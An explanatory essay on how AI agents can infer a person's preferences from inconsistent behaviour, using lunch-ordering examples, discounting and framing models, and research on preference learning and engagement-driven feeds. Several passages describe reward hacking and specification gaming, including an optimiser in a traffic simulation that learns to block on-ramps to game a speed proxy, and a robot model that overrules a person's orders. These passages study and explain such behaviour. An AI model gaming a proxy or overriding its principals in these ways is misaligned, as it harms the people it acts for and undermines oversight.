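# Delegating decisions to AI systems when human behaviour is inconsistent

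## What does an AI system need to know to decide for someone?

Delegation to an AI system means letting the system choose on a person's behalf, with or without the person's approval of each choice. Suppose an office worker lets an AI agent order her lunch every working day. An agent is a program that can act, for instance by placing and paying for an order, as well as answer questions. The agent has a record of her last twenty lunches, of which fourteen were fried chicken and six were salad. It could order what she would most probably have ordered herself, which on this record is chicken, or it could order what she wants. For most people on most days these are the same meal, but they differ if she has been trying since January to eat less fried food and gives in most days around noon.

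A person's preferences are what she wants, as distinct from what she does. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether her actual choices, her considered judgement or her welfare determines them. Any system that chooses for her needs a representation of her preferences, usually a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much she wants it. Machine learning researchers call this a reward function. If salad gets a 2 and chicken a 1, the system should order salad. A ranking would be enough for that choice. But if the chicken is available now and the salad takes forty minutes, or if the restaurant may cancel the salad but not the chicken, the system needs to know how much more she wants the salad.

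She cannot type the numbers in because she does not have them in that form. The agent has to estimate them, mostly from what she did.

### What people hand over in 2026

Very few people use AI agents to book rides or order food so far. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI launched general-purpose agents for everyday errands, Muse and Dots. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that outside agents booked only four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries. The chief executive of DoorDash, another delivery company, put its total since the agents started at "maybe several hundred orders". Uber's chief executive attributed the low use to how quickly people can order themselves. The median customer needs 90 seconds to order from Uber Eats, so an agent saves very little time.

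People delegate most in software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million individual actions by agents that run on the company's models, and software engineering accounted for almost half of them. About 73% of the actions appeared to have some human involvement, though Anthropic's own model classified them and had incomplete information about what happened downstream. People approve each step less often as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted it more often.

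OpenAI's figures for Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work, look similar. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.3% of active users in organisations had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. Most of the work was software, with some document drafting and data analysis. Johnston and colleagues describe software as a field where AI output is comparatively easy to check, which probably affects who delegates what. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of who asked for it, but there is no such test for whether a lunch was the right one.

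People say they would delegate more than they actually do, but even their stated willingness has limits. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI before to each judge nine of 45 possible tasks for an agent. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than those involving physical or mental health. Many wanted the AI to do most of the work while they kept the final say.

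### What the system has to go on

A lunch agent can draw on past orders, instructions ("no fried food on weekdays") and ratings of earlier meals. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt to individual users, separates data that exist before a task begins, such as earlier interactions and demographic details, from data that arrive while the agent works. The latter include corrections, ratings and signals the user never meant to send, such as how long she takes to respond. Consumer agents such as Muse and Dot can now access much more than an order history, including emails, logins and calendar events, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

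Economists divide such evidence into revealed and stated preferences. An observer infers a revealed preference from a person's choices, assuming that people choose what they want. A person reports a stated preference in words, ratings or instructions. Amazon's shopping assistant uses both. It can reorder previous purchases, which relies on revealed preferences, and it can buy an item once the price falls to a level the customer has set, which relies on a stated preference.

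Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish "explicit" from "implicit" preferences. They note that explicit signals tend to be informative but rare, so developers often fall back on behaviour. The office worker may mention her diet only once, but she orders lunch two hundred times a year.

The two kinds of evidence can disagree. In AI shopping, what people say and what they do seem to differ widely, though the evidence for both is weak. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* reports a survey, commissioned by the advertising agency Croud, in which 69% of Americans would let AI buy something for them without approving the particular purchase. The order counts at Uber and DoorDash suggest much less willingness to delegate. But The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping* covers 2,000 adults who already use AI for shopping, and only 9% of them would let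 it buy holiday gifts within a budget without reviewing each one. The two surveys have different samples, and agreeing to let AI buy "something" is a lower bar than letting it choose gifts, which suggests that stated preferences depend heavily on the wording. The order counts are also hard to interpret. Someone who has never ordered food through an agent may distrust agents, may not have one, or may find the app quicker, so a choice is evidence of a preference only when combined with an account of how the person came to make it.

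### From choices to a utility function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard formal method for inferring a person's preferences from her behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the program searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts with a person's actions and an assumption about how she turns preferences into actions, then searches for the utility function that best accounts for what she did. Economists do much the same in structural estimation. The method is appealing because people act on preferences they could never report as numbers. A good driver, for example, trades speed against comfort and risk at every bend, but could not say exactly how much weight she gives each.

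Everything then depends on the assumption about how preferences become actions. If the program assumed that people always take the option they want most, the record of twenty lunches would already be impossible on any fixed utility function that prefers one meal to the other, since she ordered both. So researchers allow for error. The usual rule is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

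$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha U(b)}}$$

Here *P(a)* is the probability that she chooses option *a*, *U(a)* is the utility of that option, and the sum in the denominator runs over every option on the menu. The noise parameter α sets how closely her choices follow her utilities. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) explains that α = 0 gives random choice and an infinite α gives perfect maximisation, so a high value means little noise. If one of two meals is worth one point of utility more to her than the other, she orders it 73% of the time with α = 1 and 95% of the time with α = 3.

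The program infers her preferences by applying the rule in reverse. Suppose it fixes α at 1 and compares the hypothesis that she rates chicken one point above salad with the hypothesis that she rates salad one point above chicken. Under the first hypothesis, each chicken order had a probability of 73% and each salad order 27%, and under the second these probabilities are swapped. The record contains eight more chicken orders than salad orders, so it is *e*⁸, or about 2,980, times as probable if she prefers chicken. If the program began with even odds, it would now assign a probability of almost 1 to her preferring chicken.

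With two meals, how often she orders each one determines only the product of α and the gap in utility, not α itself. A weak preference that she follows carefully therefore produces the same record as a strong preference that she follows carelessly. The orders alone are enough to infer which meal she prefers, but not how strongly she prefers it.

### Noise, false belief and bias

Under the softmax rule, for any α above zero, a person chooses the option with the highest utility most often. The rule cannot describe someone who usually orders the meal she wants less. Whether the 2,980-to-1 result can be trusted therefore depends on what kind of error produced her orders, and there are at least three kinds.

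Noise is random variation in choice. For example, a person might tap the wrong line on a menu, or pick on a whim because they do not much care that day. This variation has no consistent direction, so it averages out over many observations, and a longer record gives the AI system a more accurate estimate of what the person prefers.

A false belief, by contrast, causes the same mistake each time until someone corrects it. Suppose she avoids the salad because she thinks the restaurant dresses it with peanut oil, to which she is allergic, but the kitchen changed the recipe a year ago. Ordering chicken is sensible given what she believes, and she would keep ordering it for another two hundred meals if nobody told her about the change. An agent with access to the current ingredients list could serve her better by ordering the salad, but only if it had worked out why she orders chicken. If it assumed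 that she simply preferred chicken, it would have no reason to check the ingredients.

Bias is a systematic departure of choices from what would best serve the person's preferences. Like a false belief, it does not average out, but in ordinary cases information does not correct it. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. She has no false beliefs about cigarettes. A model could predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values. More data makes the problem worse for a program that allows only for noise. With two hundred lunches in the same proportions as before, the odds in favour of chicken go from *e*⁸ to *e*⁸⁰, whether or not the office worker would rather be eating salad.

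#### Time inconsistency

The bias that matters most for the lunch agent is probably time inconsistency, which is making a plan and then preferring to abandon it despite having no new information. Davey (2018) writes in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* that people say they want healthy food when they are relaxed and then demand greasy food when they are stressed. In slides on their paper, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give the more familiar example of wanting at night to get up early and then wanting to sleep in the next morning.

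Hyperbolic discounting is the best-known formal model of this. It multiplies the value of a reward at delay *d* by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets how steeply value falls with time. Take *k* = 1 and count the delay in days, so that the weight is 1/(1 + *d*). A person who can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/2 = 55, and takes the $100. Offer the same person $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, and the comparison is between 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44. Now the $110 wins. The person plans to wait. But as the dates approach, the values change places:

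| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of $110 one day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 20 | 4.76 | 5.00 | $110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | tie |
| 5 | 16.67 | 15.71 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | $100 |

The offer is the same in the top and bottom rows. The reversal comes from the shape of the curve. One extra day halves the weight of a reward available today, but takes only about 3% off the weight of a reward a month away. Exponential discounting never produces a reversal, because each extra day cuts value by the same proportion, whenever it falls. A person who discounted by half per day would take the $100 in both cases, which is very impatient but consistent.

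Real people are less impatient than *k* = 1 implies (few would value $110 in a month at $3.44 today), but any *k* above 0.1 gives the same switch from the $110 to the $100.

The lunch agent may get different answers depending on when it asks the office worker for her order. If she fills in a form on Sunday evening for the whole week, she may choose salad for all five days. If the agent learns only from orders she places at noon, when the chicken is twenty minutes away and the benefits of salad are months away, it will learn to send chicken. Hyperbolic discounting describes the conflict between the two sets of orders but doesn't determine which set the agent should follow, and people who fully accept the model still disagree about that.

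#### Framing effects and Allais-type choices

Like delay, framing effects make people's choices systematically inconsistent. They occur when people choose differently because the same option is described differently. A shopper may buy minced beef labelled "90% lean" but not the same beef labelled "10% fat". A utility function over meals assigns that beef a single number, so it cannot account for both choices. What an agent learns from the shopper's receipts therefore depends partly on how the shop worded its labels.

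Allais-type choices, named after the French economist Maurice Allais, concern risk. In the first choice, people can take $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. In the second, they can take an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the $5 million gamble. No utility function fits both answers if people maximise expected utility, weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the certain million requires 0.11 × *U*($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × *U*($5 million), and preferring the $5 million gamble requires the opposite. A program that fits a utility function to these answers has to treat at least one of them as noise. Allais thought the answers were reasonable and expected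 utility theory was wrong, so it is far from obvious that a system should correct for them.

### Where the question came from

Psychologists and economists had studied these patterns for decades before Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who worked at Oxford and Stanford, brought them into inverse reinforcement learning. Their model infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from a few observed choices. They saw a practical need for it because websites already used people's past behaviour to decide which stories and advertisements to show them, and methods that treated every departure from optimal choice as random error risked learning the wrong preferences.

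Two years later Evans told Davey that the work's contribution was to state the problem more precisely than others had. He also described a case that still troubled him. You promise to clean the house, but a friend invites you to a party at the last minute and you cannot resist. A program that observes you leaving has to infer whether you acted on a bias or value living for the moment.

In the conclusion of their 2016 paper, Evans and colleagues wrote that AI systems could help people with choices that involve more information than anyone can take in, or plans too long and elaborate to make unaided. For this to happen, they wrote, "we must be willing to delegate some of our choices to them", which requires systems that reliably act on people's preferences and values. Because people find it hard to specify their preferences formally in complicated domains, Evans and colleagues argued that systems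 should learn them, and that for this to work, designers must build in assumptions about how preferences relate to behaviour. They had in mind systems that filtered news feeds, recommended music and planned travel. A person could scroll past a bad recommendation from one of those, but an agent with her card details can buy something she doesn't want before she has a chance to reject it.

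## Why not copy what people do, or assume they want what they choose?

An agent that orders someone's lunch could avoid asking what he really prefers in one of two ways. It could copy him, ordering each meal about as often as he would have ordered it himself. Or it could take his choices at face value, which means assuming that he errs only at random, inferring his preferences on that assumption, and always ordering the meal that comes out on top. Both methods are simple, and either would do for someone whose mistakes really were random. The argument that they are not enough runs as follows:

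1. An agent that acts for a person will meet situations the person has never faced.
2. In those situations it needs to know what the person prefers, because past behaviour gives no direct answer.
3. It has to learn those preferences from evidence, because nobody can write them all down.
4. The evidence, especially the record of what people choose, contains systematic errors.
5. Therefore a system that ignores the errors will learn the wrong preferences and act on them.

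Evans and colleagues made most of these points in 2016, though not as a numbered list. Some of the premises are much stronger than others.

A man might eat lunch at a doughnut shop on eight of ten working days and at a café on the same street on the other two. Evans and colleagues used a similar setting, with a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café, to show that a program can misread people's preferences in ordinary situations.

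### Situations he has not faced

If the agent only had to choose between these doughnuts and this café, it could repeat his past choices and leave him no worse off. But delegation is rarely that narrow. The café may close for a fortnight, a noodle bar may open, or he may spend a week in Lisbon, where he has never bought lunch. Evans and colleagues therefore recommended learning the utility function instead of the policy, the rule that connects each situation to an action. Their slides describe preferences as the "enduring cause" of behaviour and actions as its "contingent effects". If he goes to the café because he likes vegetables, the agent can use that preference to choose his lunch in Lisbon, where knowing that he turns left out of the office is no help.

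Copying is also difficult when the agent and the person do different kinds of things. Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, later wrote an essay about inverse reinforcement learning with misspecified models, whose assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. They point out that a software agent would never perform most of the actions in books and videos. It is also hard to use records of people driving in the 1930s to improve a self-driving car, even though the task is the same.

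Still, an agent could act for this man in a new city without knowing his preferences, by predicting what he would do there and doing it, though it would also copy his lapses. A model with data on what millions of people eat could probably predict what he would order in Lisbon without representing his preferences at all. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that ordinary progress in AI would probably lead to fairly good predictions of human behaviour, whether or not anyone worked out how to infer what people want. But if custard tarts tempt him as much as doughnuts do, the agent would correctly predict that he will buy them, and so buy them for him.

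### Why he cannot just write it down

The man could give the agent instructions, such as "No doughnuts on weekdays". That rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't cover the day when the café is shut and the only other place sells burgers. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the harder example of a self-driving car, whose designers would have to put numbers on trade-offs that a good driver makes but can't state.

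*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) showed that optimising a short list of what matters most is usually unsafe. For example, a lunch agent with instructions only about sugar could follow them perfectly and still order a £40 salad that arrives at three o'clock. The paper calls a proxy, which is a utility function that stands in for the true one, "unhackable" if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. If the system may adopt any policy, including policies that randomise, this holds only when one of the two functions is constant, meaning that it ranks nothing above anything else.

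That result concerns what could go wrong, but people often manage narrow tasks with rough specifications. Christiano accepts that people can behave almost rationally in a narrow enough domain, so a simple model of their errors is about right. His example is driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Choosing lunch is closer to driving, so the agent could do it fairly well with a few instructions and the occasional correction. It would still have to fill the gaps in those instructions, most likely from the man's past orders.

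### Are the errors systematic?

The argument depends most on the claim that people's choices contain errors that do not average out. There is good field evidence for this in food choices. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a grocery delivery scheme with 389 customers in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles. Customers ordered from a list of 20 foods a week ahead. The delivery person then brought the order with some extra foods and unexpectedly let customers make up to four exchanges. Every combination they could end up with had been available the week before.

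Of these customers, 46% exchanged at least one item. They ended up with significantly fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mainly from fat, whereas random changes of mind would have gone in both directions. Sadoff and colleagues also fitted a random utility model, which allows for noise much as the softmax rule does. Their tests rejected the hypothesis that customers had the same preferences on both occasions and that their choices differed only by chance.

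A Dutch study of snacks found a similar one-sided pattern. According to Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008), about half the participants said they would choose an apple or a banana over a candy bar or a molasses waffle. When the snacks arrived a week later, 27% switched to the candy bar or waffle, while over 90% of those who had planned on an unhealthy snack chose one.

The agent can't treat choices made in advance as the true preferences and everything else as error, because advance choices contain errors too. Read and van Leeuwen found in *Predicting Hunger* that people's appetite when choosing significantly affected which snacks they picked for a later date.

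The errors in the grocery scheme were also fairly small. The median customer who made exchanges lost around 5% of utility if judged by their advance choices, but gained about as much if judged by their choices at the door. Even calling the exchanges errors therefore assumes that the advance choices are the right standard. More than half of the customers exchanged nothing, and an agent that copied them would have served them well by either standard.

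### What it costs to ignore the error

Suppose the agent applies the softmax rule to the man's ten lunches with a noise parameter of 1. Under that rule, the ratio of doughnut days to café days equals the exponential of the difference in utility. Eight to two is a ratio of 4, so doughnuts have an apparent lead of:

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Now suppose the smell from the shop adds 3 points to the pull of doughnuts when he chooses, but nothing to how much he wants them for lunch. The doughnuts' apparent lead of 1.39 includes those 3 points. Without them, the lead is 1.39 − 3 = −1.61, so he prefers the café by 1.61.

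Each doughnut lunch therefore costs him 1.61 by his own preferences, and his average loss depends only on how often he ends up with doughnuts:

| Who chooses | Days with doughnuts | Average loss per lunch |
|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 80% | 1.29 |
| A system that copies him | 80% | 1.29 |
| A system that takes his choices at face value | 100% | 1.61 |
| A system that models the temptation | 0% | 0 |

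The system that copies him reproduces his loss exactly. The system that assumes he wants what he chooses does worse than he does, because it treats the two café days, when he got the lunch he preferred, as random mistakes and eliminates them.

The perfect score in the last row depends on knowing that the temptation is worth 3. If it were worth only 1, he would prefer doughnuts by 0.39, and the face-value system would order the right lunch every day. An agent that still subtracted 3 would wrongly send him to the café. The ranking reverses only when the temptation exceeds 1.39, and the record of ten lunches is the same either way. Ignoring a bias therefore always distorts the estimate of how strongly he prefers one meal, but it gets the ranking wrong only when the bias favours the meal he appears to prefer and is larger than that apparent preference.

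### More data and better predictions

As with the office worker's chicken, a longer record would make the agent's estimate more precise but no more accurate. The standard error of the 1.39 estimate falls from roughly 0.79 after ten lunches to about 0.08 after a thousand in the same proportions, but the estimate is 3 points from the true value in both cases.

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt distinguishes model misspecification from overfitting, in which there is too little data and noise drives the estimate. He illustrates misspecification by fitting a straight line to points on a curve. The best line depends heavily on which stretch of the curve the points come from, and no line can extrapolate well to the rest.

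Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation in which the same thing happens with procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. One program models her as acting optimally apart from softmax noise. Without the noise, she would do the task on the first day or not at all, since the work is equally unpleasant on any day and finishing early is slightly better. After six days of delay, the program assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she writes it, the program treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. A second program allows for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

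Good predictions also don't show that a system has recovered someone's preferences. A model that includes the temptation and one that leaves it out both predict that the man will have doughnuts on 80% of days, so his ordinary lunches don't show which model is right. If he had to order the night before, away from the smell, the first model would predict the café on 83% of days, while the second would still predict doughnuts on 80%. Steinhardt proposes judging models by how well they predict across many situations that could arise, including ones very different from those in the data. The grocery experiment compared two such situations by letting people choose both in advance and at the door.

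Testing more situations would catch many errors, though perhaps not all. Steinhardt and Evans extend the smoker example with Bob, who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or assumes he would relapse. A model that assumes Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour accurately across a wide range of situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think he may not value it, and that an AI assistant should avoid offering him cigarettes at random moments. People judge such cases from their own experience of addiction, which is hard to turn into formal assumptions. Anyone who equates a person's settled behaviour with their preferences will reject the example, and more observations of Bob will not change their mind.

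### Other ways to get the person wrong

A model can leave out more than temptation. Steinhardt and Evans also discuss models that are wrong about what the person knew, what he could have done or what he was planning.

#### What he knew

The man may have walked to the café first on three of the eight doughnut days and found it closed, but his bank statement would show only that he bought doughnuts. In Steinhardt and Evans's version, someone travels to a café that has already shut, and a program that assumes he knew this infers that he wanted something else, such as a walk. Another person takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may believe that it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Similarly, if someone keeps resetting his passwords because he forgets them, a program might infer that resetting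 them is his goal.

The program can also lack information that the person has. Steinhardt's example is a shop whose customers prefer cold drinks on warm days but whose sales data does not include the temperature. A program might attribute the preference to something else that varies with the weather. It might also treat the variation as noise and underestimate how strongly customers prefer one drink to another.

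#### What he could have done

A program that wrongly treats an action as available to someone may infer that the person places a high value on not taking it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is also on sale. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

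Freedman and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by simulating a person who demonstrates routes across a grid and a robot that infers her preferences from them. They varied both the routes available to her and the routes the robot assumed were available. The median loss was zero for every type of error, usually because the robot still chose an equally good route. They also proved that the errors cancel out on average under certain symmetry conditions.

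But the worst losses came when the robot wrongly counted the best route among the person's options and also left out some routes she could take. These losses could be ten times as large as the worst losses from milder errors. In the extreme case, a robot learns the opposite of her true preferences.

Some actions may not be choices. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on what went on in his head beforehand, which the video does not show. A program that uses ready-made software to label the actions would adopt whatever answer the software's developers had built in.

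#### What he was planning

The man may be eating doughnuts because they are cheap and he is saving for a holiday, which ten days of lunches would not reveal. Steinhardt and Evans give a starker case, in which someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that assumes she enjoys the task predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that models her plan could be right every time, but a small error in its account of the plan could bring it below 99%. A developer who went by accuracy would then choose the program that is wrong about what she wants. That program would also predict that she will carry on with the boring task when a short cut to the goal appears.

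Steinhardt and Evans think a model with the right account of someone's plans could still make worse detailed predictions than a simpler model that mostly ignores those plans. They point to models of language. Linguistic theory suggests that these should represent the tree structure of sentences, yet simpler models that mostly ignored it were better at predicting the next word.

The available data makes plans even harder to detect. Companies tend to have short snapshots of many people, which make it difficult to tell whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one. When a company has followed one person for years, it has mostly recorded what she did online. It may know that a student read her course notes every evening, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship as a result.

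### Is copying safer?

Copying the man left him 1.29 points worse off per lunch, and acting on a mistaken estimate of his preferences left him 1.61 points worse off. The gap is small because there are only two meals, so the worst the agent can do is order doughnuts every day. A longer menu widens the gap. Suppose a delivery app also lists a box of a dozen filled doughnuts. By his own preferences the box is 4 points worse than the café, but temptation would add 6 points to its appeal, so his choices would make it look 2 points better than the café, compared with 1.39 for ordinary doughnuts. An agent that copied him would never order the box, because he never has, but one that extrapolated perfectly from his choices would order it every day and leave him 4 points worse off per lunch.

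A common argument for imitation is that it reduces specification gaming, in which a program exploits cases its programmers failed to anticipate. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes that researchers favour imitation over direct reinforcement learning for this reason. Developers already use imitation when they fine-tune language models on examples of a human expert following instructions.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how badly optimisation can go wrong in several simulations. In each one they began with a base policy, meaning a reasonable way of behaving such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that correlated with the true objective as long as the system behaved that way. They then trained a system to maximise the proxy. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short commutes. The system learned to have self-driving cars block the motorway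 on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. In the glucose simulation, the system gave insulin to patients with diabetes and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. They also trained a language model against a small model of people's ratings and used a larger model of those ratings as the truth. Higher scores are better in every row:

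| True score | Base policy | Maximise the proxy | Maximise the proxy but stay close to the base policy | Maximise the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Maximising the proxy was far worse than leaving the base policy alone, but staying close to the base policy while pursuing the proxy was better than either. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the improvement:

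$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each Δ is the gain over the base policy, each σ is the standard deviation of the score under the base policy, and *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true objective. χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. The further it departs, the more the proxy score has to rise before the true objective is certain to improve.

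This compromise between copying and optimising would not help the man with the doughnuts. The bound requires a positive correlation, but the agent has ranked his two meals the wrong way round, so the correlation is −1. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to its estimate of his utility and to the usual penalty for departing from his habits (the KL divergence). It would order doughnuts on 94% of days and he would lose 1.52 per lunch, which is better than 1.61 but still worse than copying. On a full menu, the method could help, because the correlation would probably be positive, since he also avoids many dishes because he dislikes them.

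*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of plausible proxies instead of a single one. A lunch agent could similarly hedge between the hypothesis that he prefers doughnuts by 1.39 and the hypothesis that he prefers the café by 1.61. If it minimised the worst possible loss from a single order, it would choose the café by a narrow margin. But its set would include the second hypothesis only if somebody had already thought of temptation.

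Following orders raises the same issue as copying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot orders and sometimes makes mistakes. It proves that a robot with the right model of the person can infer her preferences from her orders, act on them, and do at least as well in expectation as if it had obeyed. If she is not perfectly rational, it can do better. But the mistakes in the model are softmax noise, which means she is most likely to order what she prefers. A robot that used this method on the man's lunch orders would eventually obey him on the eight doughnut days and overrule him on the two café days.

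In their simulations, a robot still does better than an obedient one if its model of what the person cares about includes irrelevant features. If the model leaves out relevant features, the robot can do worse, and it disobeys more often than it should. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that the robot obey the first several orders and test whether the preferences it infers from each one would have led it to do the same thing. If they often would not, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. This test works for missing features but would not detect the temptation, because with two meals, an estimate based on a single order for doughnuts always leads to doughnuts. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

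Copying may also be less safe than it appears. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a post on an AI alignment forum, argues that a model flexible enough to imitate human decisions well should end up approximating the process that produces them, which involves planning. If so, the copy would contain a planner, which developers may have been trying to avoid by choosing imitation. The post presents this as an observation, not an experimental result, so developers have reason to check for the problem but not to expect it.

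A more certain limitation is that copying cannot improve on the person. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". That may be enough for someone who only wants to save 90 seconds on an order, but the man with the doughnuts might reasonably hope for a better lunch than he buys himself. To provide one, the agent has to identify which of his choices to disregard. Inverse reinforcement learning does this with a model of his mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Christiano doubts that such a model is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Models are usually improved by making their predictions more accurate, but that does not show which choices were mistakes.

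## What have systems that learn from clicks and ratings done?

Social media companies have for years inferred what people want from what they do, and on a very large scale. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will engage with and put those at the top of her feed. When she opens the feed, she is delegating, in a small way, the choice of what to read. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

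*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) says that these systems predict clicks, while their designers hope to identify preferences. It finds the same mismatch in medicine, where an algorithm may learn the diagnoses that radiologists make in the moment instead of the ones they would reach on reflection.

Many people regret the time they spend on social media. This could happen even on a platform that had no interest in profit, though the obvious explanation is that platforms sell advertising and so profit from attention whether or not users enjoy themselves.

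### A platform with good intentions

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly all the potato chips in the bowl beside him. The host could conclude that he loves them and refill the bowl, but he may be hoping she will move it. In the paper's model, the platform's sole aim is to make its users better off, but it observes only how long they stay.

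The model divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a long-run self, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. A visit to the platform works like this:

1. The long-run self decides whether to open the app. It considers the whole session, including the part it will not control.
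2. The user watches an item. With probability *p*, the item appeals to her impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
3. If the item does not appeal to her impulsive self, her long-run self decides whether to stay.
4. After each item, there is a probability *q* that her long-run self still wants more. Otherwise she has had enough, and any further items are worth nothing to her.

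Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content and *q* its span. The model's other two quantities are *v*, the average value of an item while she is still interested, and *W*, what she could have gained by doing something else in the same time.

Her session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until she has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each of these leaves her better off by *v* − *W*. The second lasts for as long as her impulsive self keeps her there, which is *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs her *W*. Adding the phases together gives her expected utility *S* and the expected length of her session *T*:

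$$E[S] = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

If the first expression is negative, she does not open the app at all, and both values are zero.

The platform observes *T* but not *S*. A larger *q* and a larger *p* both lengthen the session, but they have opposite effects on the user. Suppose an item is worth 3 to her while she is interested and her time is worth 1 per item:

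| Change to the feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Content holds her interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Content is more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Content is more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Content is slightly more moreish than that | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows look identical to the platform, because in both cases sessions grow from five items to nine. If its engineers took the growth for success and kept making the content more moreish, sessions would keep getting longer until *p* passed about 0.91, when she would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. They think this explains why people who delete their accounts are often the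 ones who used them most.

Moreish content is not always bad for the user, since it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item rises steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. The user is then best off when *p* is about 0.55, with sessions of about six items. Longer sessions mean she is better off up to that point and worse off after it. Sessions are longest, at nearly 20 items, when *p* is about 0.94, and by then the app is worth nothing to her.

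A user's sessions can also be too long when she has no inner conflict. If a platform replaced one short instructional video with a long series that teaches the same thing, she might stay longer because she would need more time to learn it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. A long and disappointing session therefore does not by itself show that someone's preferences are inconsistent.

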